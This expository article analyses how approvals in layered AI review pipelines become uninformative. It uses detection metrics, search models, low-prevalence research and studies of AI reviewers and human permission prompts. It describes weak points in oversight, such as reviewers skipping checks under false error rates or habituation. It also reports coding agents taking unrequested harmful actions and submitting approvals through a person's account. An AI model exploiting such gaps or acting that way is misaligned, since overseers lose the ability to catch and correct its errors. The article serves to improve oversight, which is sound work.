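# Detecting vacuous approval in layered AI review and oversight pipelines

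## When an approval carries no information

In layered review, a piece of work goes through several checkers in turn before it takes effect. Each checker, which may be a person, a language model, a trained classifier or a fixed rule, must approve or reject the work before it goes on. Organisations increasingly review AI output this way, and they give part of the checking to other AI systems because, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues note in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), people cannot keep up with the volume.

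Suppose a coding agent, a language model that writes and edits software on its own, proposes a change to a company's product. A rule filter first rejects the change if an automated test fails. An LLM judge, a second language model, then accepts or rejects it. A human engineer reviews it last, and if the engineer approves, the company releases it. Real pipelines are similar. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes one at Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds credit-analysis software. Under its rules, a change could enter the main branch only after it had passed a required test run and an account other than the author's had approved it. Sessions of the coding agent Claude Code reviewed some changes before that approval. Coding agents had a part in at least 657 of the 786 changes that the team merged over twelve weeks.

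An approval in such a chain is evidence that the change is sound only if the checker would have been less likely to approve a faulty one. If a checker approves faulty and sound changes equally often, its approval is vacuous, because it gives no information about whether the change is sound. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, place this among the less noticeable failures of deployed AI. An organisation can formally keep a human in the loop after the reviewers have lost the time, evidence or authority to scrutinise anything, which weakens the mechanism that would have caught other errors.

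A pipeline that fails to record or enforce rejections correctly can look, from outside, like one with vacuous approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the word "gate" in a workflow diagram implies causal control, and recommends injecting failures to test whether a rejection blocks every path. At Bashi AI, one merge script recorded failed checks as passing. Engineers can find this kind of fault by following a rejected item through the system. Vacuous approval can occur even when the pipeline handles every rejection correctly.

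### The rates behind an approval

Call any fault for which a checker should reject an item a defect. Four quantities then describe the checker's work:

- The defect rate, q, is the share of items reaching the checker that are defective.
- The detection rate, d, is the share of defective items that the checker rejects.
- The false rejection rate, f, is the share of sound items that the checker rejects.
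- Discrimination, J, is d − f.

The statistician W. J. Youden proposed J in 1950 for medical tests. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the verdict does not depend on whether the item is defective. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing LLM judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In papers that treat a valid item as "positive", d is called the true negative rate.

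The approval rate follows in two steps. Approved items are either defective ones that the checker missed, a share q(1 − d) of everything submitted, or sound ones that it passed, a share (1 − q)(1 − f). Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, use the same sum to model how often an LLM judge labels an output valid. Adding the two shares and multiplying out gives the approval rate:

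a = 1 − f − qJ

Dividing the missed defects by all approvals gives the share of approved items that are still defective:

q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

If J is zero, then d equals f, the factor (1 − d) cancels, and the share is q, so approved items are faulty at the same rate as submitted ones.

Suppose 1,000 changes reach a checker and 20 of them are defective, so q is 2%. Checker A rejects 16 of the defective changes and 14 of the sound ones. Its detection rate is 80%, its false rejection rate is 1.4%, and J is 0.79. Of the 970 changes it approves, 4 (0.4%) are defective. Checker B rejects 30 changes at random. On average, fewer than one of those is defective, so about 19 of the 970 changes it approves (2.0%) are defective. Both checkers approve 97% of changes, the same share of permission prompts that Claude Code users approve, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default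 in Claude Code* (2026).

The two checkers respond differently when the defect rate changes. Collot and colleagues show that a judge's measured rate changes by J times the change in the true rate. If the coding agent's defect rate doubled to 4%, Checker A's approval rate would fall by 1.6 percentage points, while Checker B's would stay the same.

### How discrimination reaches zero

The simplest way is to approve everything, so that d and f are both zero. A tired engineer can do this, and so can a piece of software. When Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited the automatic checkers of several existing agent benchmarks in *VerifierBench*, they had to drop 35 tasks from one benchmark because its parser counted skipped tests as passes. A checker that rejects everything issues no approvals, but its J is also zero, even though its detection rate is 100%. Yin and colleagues asked 19 language models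 to write checking programs for agent tasks, and at least 87.9% of the wrong rejections in the records they analysed came from programs that rejected every solution to their task.

An approval decided at random carries no information, whatever the approval rate. Few checkers decide purely at random, but an engineer who sends back every thirtieth change to meet a quota and a judge whose verdict depends mostly on sampling noise both come close.

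A checker is harder to catch when it consistently bases its verdicts on something unrelated to the defect. Suppose an LLM judge rejects changes with short descriptions, but short descriptions are no more common among buggy changes than among sound ones. The judge rejects some changes, passes others, and gives reasons. Rerunning it would not expose the problem, as it would for a random checker, because the verdicts would stay the same. An irrelevant feature also decided one case in *VerifierBench*, where a checking program for a banking task rejected all nine valid solutions because they used a permitted read-only query missing from the program's list of allowed tools.

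Consistency statistics do not help much here. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, computed a standard reliability coefficient of 0.522 for an LLM judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts on the same answers. The coefficient depended on the set of answers and hardly at all on who had marked them. Calculating either d or f requires knowing which items were defective, and a log of verdicts does not contain that information.

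Whether an approval is unrelated to the defect also depends on the kind of defect. Suppose ten of the 20 faulty changes crash the program and ten open a security hole, and the judge rejects every crash but approves insecure changes at the same rate as sound ones. Its overall J is about 0.5, but its approval carries no information about security.

A checker that copies an earlier verdict can have a respectable J and still add nothing. Suppose the LLM judge is Checker A and the engineer copies its verdicts. Testing the engineer alone on 1,000 changes, with the judge's verdicts attached, would give a J of 0.79. In the chain, however, the engineer sees only the 970 changes that the judge approved and approves them all, including the 4 defective ones the judge missed. The joint miss rate, the share of defective items that every checker approves, is 20% with or without the engineer. A later checker's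 discrimination matters only among the items that reach it, and here it is zero.

In part of the Bashi AI pipeline, agents often submitted approvals through a script that approved a change only if all the automated checks on that revision had passed. On its own, the script just repeated the checks' result under a person's name. In the intended workflow, an agent session reviewed the change before running the script, so the approval could reflect a separate judgement. Sometimes the approval recorded a decision made by the technical lead, Manji, who kept no record distinguishing these cases. From 3 October 2026, the team merged 263 changes under full enforcement, excluding those from dependency bots. Of these, 71 had only approvals that an agent had submitted through Manji's account.

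### A lenient threshold or a lost ability

When a checker's detection rate falls, the checker may have become worse at telling good items from bad, or it may still see the difference and demand more evidence before it rejects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people report faint signals, treats these as separate quantities. In the account that Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) give in *Beyond detection rate*, every item presents the observer with some amount of evidence. Applied to review, defective items present more evidence of a fault than sound ones on average, but the two distributions overlap. The checker rejects an item when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ (and distinct from the detection rate d), is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. With a rejected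 defect as a "hit" and a rejected sound item as a "false alarm", the formulas in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) become:

d′ = z(d) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(d) + z(f)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, and the formulas assume that both distributions have the same spread. A higher c means a more lenient checker. Checker A has a d′ of about 3.0 and a c of 0.7. Checker B has a d′ of zero.

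If Checker A's d′ stays at 3.0 but its threshold rises to a c of 2.4, it rejects only flagrant cases, which are 4 of the 20 defective changes and practically none of the sound ones. J falls from 0.79 to 0.20, and raising the threshold further would bring it arbitrarily close to zero. A low J therefore shows that the approvals carry little information, but not why. As Chen and colleagues observe, the remedies are opposite, because a checker that cannot distinguish defective changes from sound ones needs replacing with a more capable one, while a checker with a misplaced threshold needs recalibrating.

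Their experiment shows a clear case of a moving threshold, though it moved towards rejection. Five language models judged recommendations on 19 compliance tasks, and the experimenters varied how much detail each recommendation gave about its own checking. The models always had the evidence that exposed each error. With no account of checking, they rejected 99% of the wrong recommendations and 39% of the correct ones. With a detailed account, they rejected practically all of the wrong ones and 60% of the correct ones. J fell from 0.60 to 0.40, while d′ rose from 2.4 to 2.7. The increase in false rejections is clear, but the small rise in d′ means little because, with detection so close to 100%, it depends on a handful of misses and on the statistical correction for extreme rates.

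Changing the prompt can produce the same kind of trade. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o made 19 wrong acceptances and 184 wrong rejections on one set of programming problems when asked only for a verdict. When it was also asked to explain the verdict, it made no wrong acceptances and 451 wrong rejections. Two judges can also differ mainly in threshold. One judge that Jain and colleagues tested rejected 53.5% of invalid outputs and 16.2% of valid ones, while a more typical, lenient judge from the same group would reject about 25% and 4%. Both have a d′ of about 1.1.

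The theory fits language models less well than fixed instruments, because it assumes that a judge's reading of the evidence stays the same when its decision threshold moves. In code review, *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) found that changing the costs and decision threshold stated in the prompt changed the probability of failure that models reported for the same patch and evidence. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI and told them how common each kind was. Most of the models that had gone through post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, shifted their answers by more than the stated frequency warranted. An LLM judge told that defects are rare may therefore lean further towards approval than the rarity justifies.

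The same experiments also showed a failure that no threshold can explain. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers often ranked the texts in reverse. A threshold shifts the verdicts on all items in the same direction, so it cannot make sensitivity negative. In these cases, the information was present inside the model, but the model used it wrongly or did not use it when answering.

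Telling a more lenient threshold from lost sensitivity requires checking how often the checker rejects sound items. Both lower detection, but lost sensitivity raises false rejections, while a more lenient threshold lowers them. If a checker already rejects almost no sound items, that rate has no room to fall, and Skinner and Giesbrecht warn that the two explanations then become indistinguishable. Many release gates are probably in that position, since a gate that often blocked good work would soon be changed or removed.

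### Why overall accuracy misleads

The most familiar summary of a checker is its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. In the notation above it equals qd + (1 − q)(1 − f). Detection enters with weight q, so at a defect rate of 2% the whole difference between catching every defect and catching none is worth two points. For the 1,000 changes in the example:

| Checker | Defects rejected (of 20) | Sound changes rejected (of 980) | Approval rate | Defective share of approvals | J | Accuracy |
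|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 14 | 97.0% | 0.4% | 0.79 | 98.2% |
| A with a lenient threshold | 4 | 0 | 99.6% | 1.6% | 0.20 | 98.4% |
| B, random | about 1 | about 29 | 97.0% | 2.0% | 0 | 95.1% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 2.0% | 0 | 98.0% |

Checker A's accuracy rises when it stops catching three quarters of the defects it used to catch. Approving everything is only 0.2 percentage points less accurate than Checker A. A stricter checker that caught 18 of the 20 defects and wrongly rejected 49 sound changes would have the highest J, 0.85, but the lowest accuracy, 94.9%.

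Collot and colleagues report a real choice of this kind between two judges for safety violations, tested on 1,000 items of which 83 were violations. The first judge missed 20 violations and had a Youden's J of 0.61. The second missed 36 and had a J of 0.49. The second was more accurate, 90% to 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms on the 917 harmless items. Labelling every item harmless would have been 91.7% accurate, which is higher than either judge.

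A low error rate can also hide the direction of the errors. The judge in Zhu's experiment, which checked whether short science answers contained required points, was wrong on only 4.72% of verdicts. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all its mistakes were undeserved approvals. Nearly half the points in that test were absent. If only 2% had been, a judge with the same two rates would have been wrong on about 0.3% of verdicts, despite being no better at detecting absent points.

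The detection rate is not enough on its own, because a program that rejects everything catches every invalid solution. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), language models reviewing hardware designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct code, and the benchmark's first recommendation to teams is to measure false rejections explicitly. The acceptance rate for good work can also mislead on its own. When Yin and colleagues gave one model more reasoning effort on one class of tasks, its checking programs accepted 63 more valid solutions but also 128 more invalid ones.

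J weights the two error rates equally, but a team that fears a bad release more than a delay may sensibly prefer a checker with a lower J and a higher detection rate. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the stricter behaviour was worthwhile only if a missed error was about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. Estimates of J are also less precise when defects are rare, although its true value does not depend on how common they are. Checker A's detection rate of 80% is based on only 20 defective changes, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to 94%. Finding even those 20 would require determining whether each of the 1,000 changes was defective.

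## Why checkers check less when errors are rare or trust is high

A checker's detection rate depends partly on how hard the checker looks, which takes time. An engineer who has seen only sound changes for months has a reason to spend that time elsewhere. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats this choice as a search problem and calculates how much checking is worthwhile at a given defect rate.

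### Checking as a search

The model describes a worker who checks drafts written by an AI system. Its central formula comes from the theory of search that B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a draft contains a defect, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. If κ is 5 minutes, then 5 minutes of checking finds 63% of defects, 10 minutes finds 86% and 15 minutes finds 95%, so each extra minute achieves less than the one before.

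A defect that the worker finds costs R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs c minutes to deal with later, where c is larger than R. (In this section c is a cost, not the criterion from signal detection theory.) If a share q of drafts is defective, the expected cost of a draft in minutes is

V + q[s(V)R + (1 − s(V))c]

and the worker chooses V to make this as small as possible. The first minute of checking finds a defect with a probability of roughly q/κ, and finding one saves c − R minutes. That minute is therefore worth spending only if q is above the threshold

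q† = κ/(c − R)

Below q†, the best checking time is zero. Above it, the worker should check until the share of drafts with an undiscovered defect has fallen to q†, which takes

V* = κ ln(q/q†)

minutes per draft. Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, so an escaped defect costs ten hours and q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The formulas then give:

| Defect rate of drafts | Best checking time | Detection rate | Drafts released with a defect |
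|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

Until the defect rate falls to the threshold of 0.85%, a better drafting system speeds up the work but doesn't lower the defect rate of released drafts, because the worker checks less as drafts improve. The model has no false rejections, so the detection rate is also the checker's discrimination, J. It falls as drafts improve and reaches zero at the threshold. From then on, every approval is vacuous, even though the worker has made no mistake and the released drafts have fewer defects than before.

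The exact figures depend on the search formula. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the share of escaped defects was no longer constant. The threshold also assumes that the worker knows the defect rate, which at this level would take hundreds of audited drafts to establish. A worker who has stopped checking cannot notice if the rate later rises.

The model implies that adding one checker can lead the next to stop checking. Suppose an engineer with these costs reviews a coding agent's changes, of which 2% are defective. Working alone, the engineer should spend 4.3 minutes on each change and catch 58% of the defects, so 0.85% of changes are released with a defect. If Checker A, the LLM judge with a detection rate of 80%, reviews the changes first, only 0.4% of those that reach the engineer are defective, and the engineer should stop checking. The released defect rate is then 0.4%, still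 lower than with the engineer alone. But a manager who expected the engineer to keep catching 58% of the remaining defects would predict a rate under 0.2%, less than half the real one.

The ten hours lost to an escaped defect often fall on someone other than the reviewer. If the reviewer bears only one of them, the same formula puts the reviewer's own threshold at 10%. Skipping the check is then sensible for the reviewer, even though it loses the organisation time.

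### Why over-trust looks like efficiency

How long a worker checks each draft depends on the defect rate they expect. If the true rate is 10% but the worker believes it is 1%, they check each draft for about 50 seconds instead of 12.3 minutes, and 8.5% of drafts go out with a defect instead of 0.85%. This saves about 12 minutes per draft, including time no longer spent on repairs, so anyone who measures only review time will record an improvement. But the extra defects add about 46 minutes of work per draft later, for a net loss of about 34 minutes.

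In general, a worker who underestimates the defect rate by a factor of m, but still does some checking, loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft. In this example, the worker loses 33.5 minutes by underestimating the rate tenfold, but only 7 by overestimating it tenfold. These figures again depend on the search formula, but Lijo proves that for any detection curve, a worker who believes defects are rarer never checks more or lets fewer defects through.

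### An AI reviewer with a false error rate

Lijo tested this prediction on AI reviewers, where an experimenter can set the true error rate and control what the reviewer knows about it. Each draft they reviewed was a short brief giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. The nine figures came from quarterly reports filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission too recently to be in the models' training data. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or with two digits swapped.

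The reviewer was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. To check a figure, it had to call a tool that displayed one line of one company's statement, and nine lookups covered every line. The tool's server logged every call, so the experiment measured effort directly. According to the prompt, each lookup took 3 minutes and each escaped error lost ten hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and saved time on average when the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

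When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. In another 120 reviews, the reviewer could choose how much to check, and the prompt gave the true error rate. Average effort rose with that rate, as the model predicts, but 96% of individual reviews used either no lookups or all nine. The reviewer checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews at an error rate of 2%, every line in about half of them at 5%, and every line in all of them from 10% upwards. The search model predicts a gradual increase instead. Partial checking had some value, since a single lookup caught about a third of the errors. The reviewer mostly ignored that value, but lost little by doing so in this task.

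In the over-trust test, 30% of the 40 drafts contained an error. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer looked up nearly everything and no wrong figure got through. When told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft and none in 29 of the reviews. Nine of the 12 defective drafts (22.5% of all briefs) went out with a wrong figure, so the detection rate fell from 100% to 25%. Using the time values in the prompt, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per draft but caused an average loss of 135 minutes per draft later.

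This reviewer could still recognise errors, though someone who saw only its verdicts might think otherwise. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, and every escaped error came from a review that had not looked at such a line. A more capable model or a stricter threshold for rejection would not fix this, because in those reviews the reviewer never collected the evidence that either would use.

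Warning the reviewer about the figure did not fix this either. In a third group of 40 reviews, the prompt again gave the rate as 3% but added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. The reviewer still made seven fewer lookups than with the true rate, and 17.5% of briefs went out with an error. In 26 of these reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing, perhaps because it had no other number to use in its calculation. Leaving the figure out may work better than warning against it. In a separate set of 20 drafts, with no information about the drafter, the reviewer checked every line. Those drafts turned out to contain no errors, so the result doesn't show whether the reviewer would have caught any.

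The experiment covered one model on one kind of task, with 12 defective drafts in each group. Its prompt stated the costs, and the claimed rate of 3% was below the break-even rate of 4.5%, so skipping the check was the right choice for a reviewer that believed the figure. The result is good evidence that a false track record can stop an AI reviewer from checking if it weighs costs in this way. It is weaker evidence about reviewers whose prompts mention no costs, and no direct evidence about people.

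### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, often without deciding to check less. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching displays for a target missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a later experiment with X-ray images of luggage. Volunteers missed about 20% of the guns and knives when half the bags contained one, and about 40% when 2% did.

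The best evidence from real work comes from a Boston hospital, where Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases, half with cancer, in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. False alarms were less common in the clinic, at 20% against 27%, though that difference could be chance. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the second session was an experiment, but Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful in that session.

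On those figures, J was 0.61 in the session and 0.50 in the clinic, so the radiologists' verdicts were still quite informative. Checkers may do worse when targets are much rarer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players looking for illegal items. The players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The common and rare items were different, so the rarest may also have been harder to see.

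The usual explanation is that when targets are rare, people give up sooner on a display where they have found nothing and require more evidence before they call something a target. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in this evidence criterion towards answering "absent", with no reliable loss of sensitivity. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that publication bias has inflated the average. The shift was also larger in experiments that gave feedback after every trial, which few reviewers get at work.

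*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. The researchers asked 60 people to search for letters and interrupted them after a quarter of the trials to ask whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. The evidence is correlational and relies on self-reports, but if the explanation is right, many of these misses are lapses of attention rather than decisions about what to report.

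A worker in Lijo's model skips the check because it isn't worth the effort, and would resume if the stakes or the believed defect rate rose. The low-prevalence effect, by contrast, occurs even in people who are trying to find the target and can look for as long as they like. In experiments by Kunar and colleagues, volunteers missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the task, though signing a pledge to do their best made no difference with mammograms. The description "cognitively impenetrable", quoted in Scientific American to mean that people cannot overcome the effect by reminding themselves that the search is important, is therefore a little too strong. False feedback that volunteers were missing about 40% of cancers reduced misses but raised false alarms, so it moved the criterion without improving sensitivity. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out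 in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that the effect also persists when people are forced to wait before they answer or are shown which parts of the display they have yet to look at.

The AI reviewer also differed from human checkers in what it did after looking. It corrected every error it looked up. Eye-tracking studies cited by Dewis and colleagues found that people miss rare targets mostly because they never look at them, but that even when people look straight at a rare target, they are more likely to dismiss it than they would be if targets were common. An order to inspect every line would therefore have fixed the AI reviewer's problem but only part of the human one.

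All these experiments used images, so they don't show whether the effect is as strong for someone reading code or contracts. The effect also does not appear in every visual task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, in a search that people found fairly easy. Still, most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues collected had targets in 2% to 5% of displays, and a release gate could easily have a defect rate in that range.

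### When there are more items than reviewing time

A careful reviewer who knows the true defect rate can still run out of time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the constraint as an inequality:

number of items × reviewing time each item needs ≤ reviewing time available

If the items need more review time than the reviewer has, the reviewer must skip some or give each one less time than it needs. If this continues long enough, review becomes nominal, whatever the reviewer intends. Approvals continue at the usual rate, and the institution appears to outsiders to work as before.

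Under the search formula, the detection rate falls quickly as the number of changes grows. Suppose an engineer has six hours a day for review and a κ of 5 minutes. With 20 changes a day, each gets 18 minutes and the engineer catches 97% of the defects. With 60 changes, each gets 6 minutes and the rate is 70%. With 200, each gets less than 2 minutes and the rate is 30%. The engineer could instead give 20 of the 200 changes a full review and approve the other 180 unread. Those 20 approvals would be meaningful evidence about the changes, but the overall detection rate would be about 10%, and nobody could tell the two kinds of approval apart unless the log recorded which changes the engineer had read.

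Naito presents the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis, but cites evidence from the US patent office that supports it. Examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. A 2017 study by Frakes and Wasserman found that after promotion they searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less likely to be valid.

Better drafts do not necessarily reduce the pressure on reviewers. Naito notes that if AI halves the error rate of submissions but triples their number, harmful approvals rise by half. Hiring more reviewers helps only for a time if the load keeps compounding. At 30% growth a year, doubling their capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work enters review.

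The argument applies most directly to institutions that anyone can submit to, such as patent offices, courts and journals. A company that reviews the output of its own coding agents can limit that output to what its reviewers have time to read, and it can use automated tests for the checks that need no judgement.

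## Human reviewers and habitual approval

Even when they have enough time, people sometimes approve work without checking it, either because an automated system has already approved it (automation bias) or because they have answered so many similar requests that approving has become a habit.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the two forms that automation bias usually takes: errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong guidance from the system, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. Suppose the LLM judge in the coding pipeline adds comments to each change before the engineer reads it. The engineer makes an error of commission by deleting a safety check that was wrongly marked as redundant in a comment, and an error of omission by approving a change with a security hole because no comment mentioned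 it. Omission is probably the greater danger at a final gate, because every defect the judge missed reaches the engineer without a comment.

Reviewers can become habituated to approving requests even if they don't trust the system. An engineer who thinks poorly of a coding agent can still approve its hundredth request without reading it. *Clinical cognition in the age of cardiovascular AI* makes a similar distinction in medicine between automation bias, in which users trust a model too much, and alert fatigue, in which too many warnings make users pay less attention to each one. The two problems probably need different remedies. Showing reviewers the system's mistakes might correct excessive trust, but it would not reduce how many requests they have to review.

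### One dangerous command in a session

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command that the user's settings do not already allow. These permission prompts are short, frequent and similar, so habits form easily. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people screen them. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and approving it never ran anything harmful.

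The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including all but six of those the testers refused.

Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused safe commands, so their discrimination, J, is uncertain. Claude Code users reject 3% of all permission prompts in ordinary use. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate, J was about 0.11.

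J would have been even lower late in a session. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Assuming the same 3% false-alarm rate, J after 50 prompts would be 0.02, and an approval would lower the odds that a command was dangerous by only 2%. The classifier's detection rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise.

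This decline fits habituation, but it may also occur because people who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth prompt more often than careful people do. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. A habit formed during the session also cannot explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands that appeared early. Some testers may already have had the habit, and some may have trusted Claude not to propose anything harmful. The low-prevalence effect would also add misses.

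The testers also had no project of their own to lose. A command that wipes a disposable folder does them little harm, and in Lijo's model a reviewer with nothing at stake should not check at all. Users with their own code and passwords at risk might well do better, but to match the classifier they would need about six and a half times the testers' detection rate. The testers knew they were being evaluated, however, which gave them a reason for care that ordinary users lack.

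The study is therefore good evidence that people can miss most dangerous commands in such prompts, but weaker evidence of exactly how often users miss them at work. It is also Anthropic's own study, published to justify making auto mode the default. A full comparison would need the classifier's false rejection rate in the same test, which Anthropic does not give. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

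### Approved commands and rejected plans

Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. It takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through commands by reflex, and the rejection rate for plans as a sign that they scrutinise other requests more closely.

The two figures do not establish that, because a reviewer who never made a mistake would produce both if 3% of commands and 39% of plans deserved rejection. There is also good reason to expect more objections to plans. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. Participants described drafting plans with an agent over several rounds, questioning its design choices and asking for more detail before it wrote any code. When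 developers work this way, rejecting a plan is an ordinary step in deciding what to build, and a command that follows from an agreed plan usually leaves less to object to.

Users' settings are clearer evidence that many do not want to review commands. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that bypass mode. Choosing to stop reviewing is different from approving by habit, although tiredness with the prompts may cause both.

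Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It looked for harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested and that were at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Such actions appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were working on real projects, so the objection about stakes applies less here. But they had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work could account for some of the gap. A model also graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions from accounts that shared their data.

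### An adviser that gets worse

Claude Code prompts the reviewer for a decision without recommending one. In other settings, the reviewer receives an explicit recommendation, and its quality can change without notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a change in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The participants are called physicians in the paper, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound wave on the screen also came from a different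 recording.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so they overrode 58% of it. Their review still helped, because from the second block onwards they did better than the AI alone. But they did worse than physicians who had not yet seen the advice. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

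Much of this deference was reasonable given what the physicians believed. Suppose a physician who is right 80% of the time disagrees with a system that is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, the system is right in about 86% of such disagreements, so the physician should usually defer. If the system is right only half the time, the physician is right in 80% of disagreements and should usually keep their own answer. Like the AI reviewer in Lijo's over-trust test, the physicians were working from an outdated or false figure. Their trust ratings for the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, even though its accuracy fell from 90% to zero.

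The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline. The mismatched picture could have contributed too. But half the physicians answered once before they saw the advice, and those first answers did not become measurably less accurate, even in the last block. This suggests that the bad advice caused most of the decline.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

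Schlicker and colleagues included those first answers to test a common remedy called cognitive forcing, in which a reviewer must commit to a view before seeing the AI's recommendation and may then revise it. This is meant to make people test the advice against their own reasoning. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such techniques can reduce overreliance on AI, and Schlicker and colleagues expected the same.

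The trial showed no overall benefit from answering before seeing the advice. In the last block, physicians who answered first were right 52% of the time after revision, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from roughly −2 to 27 points. This is only weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it is evidence against a large benefit when the advice is always wrong.

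A larger study, published by Orson Xu and colleagues in August 2026, suggests the opposite. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, participants deferred more to the tool when they saw its answer before forming their own. This was true of physicians too, and the effect was particularly strong when the tool explained its answer in fluent language. The university's account gives no figure for the difference, so it is hard to say how much protection deciding first would provide.

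The results may conflict because the physicians in the heart-sound trial became less sure of their first answers over the session, although those answers were as accurate as before. This confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. A first opinion protects a reviewer from wrong advice only if the reviewer is willing to stand by it. Once the system had deteriorated, the first answers were better than the revised ones. An organisation that kept the first answers and sent disagreements to another person would have preserved information that the physicians lost by revising.

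### Experience and training

In Xu's experiment, physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it more. Among laypeople, explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Beginners may lack the knowledge that experts can use to check an explanation.

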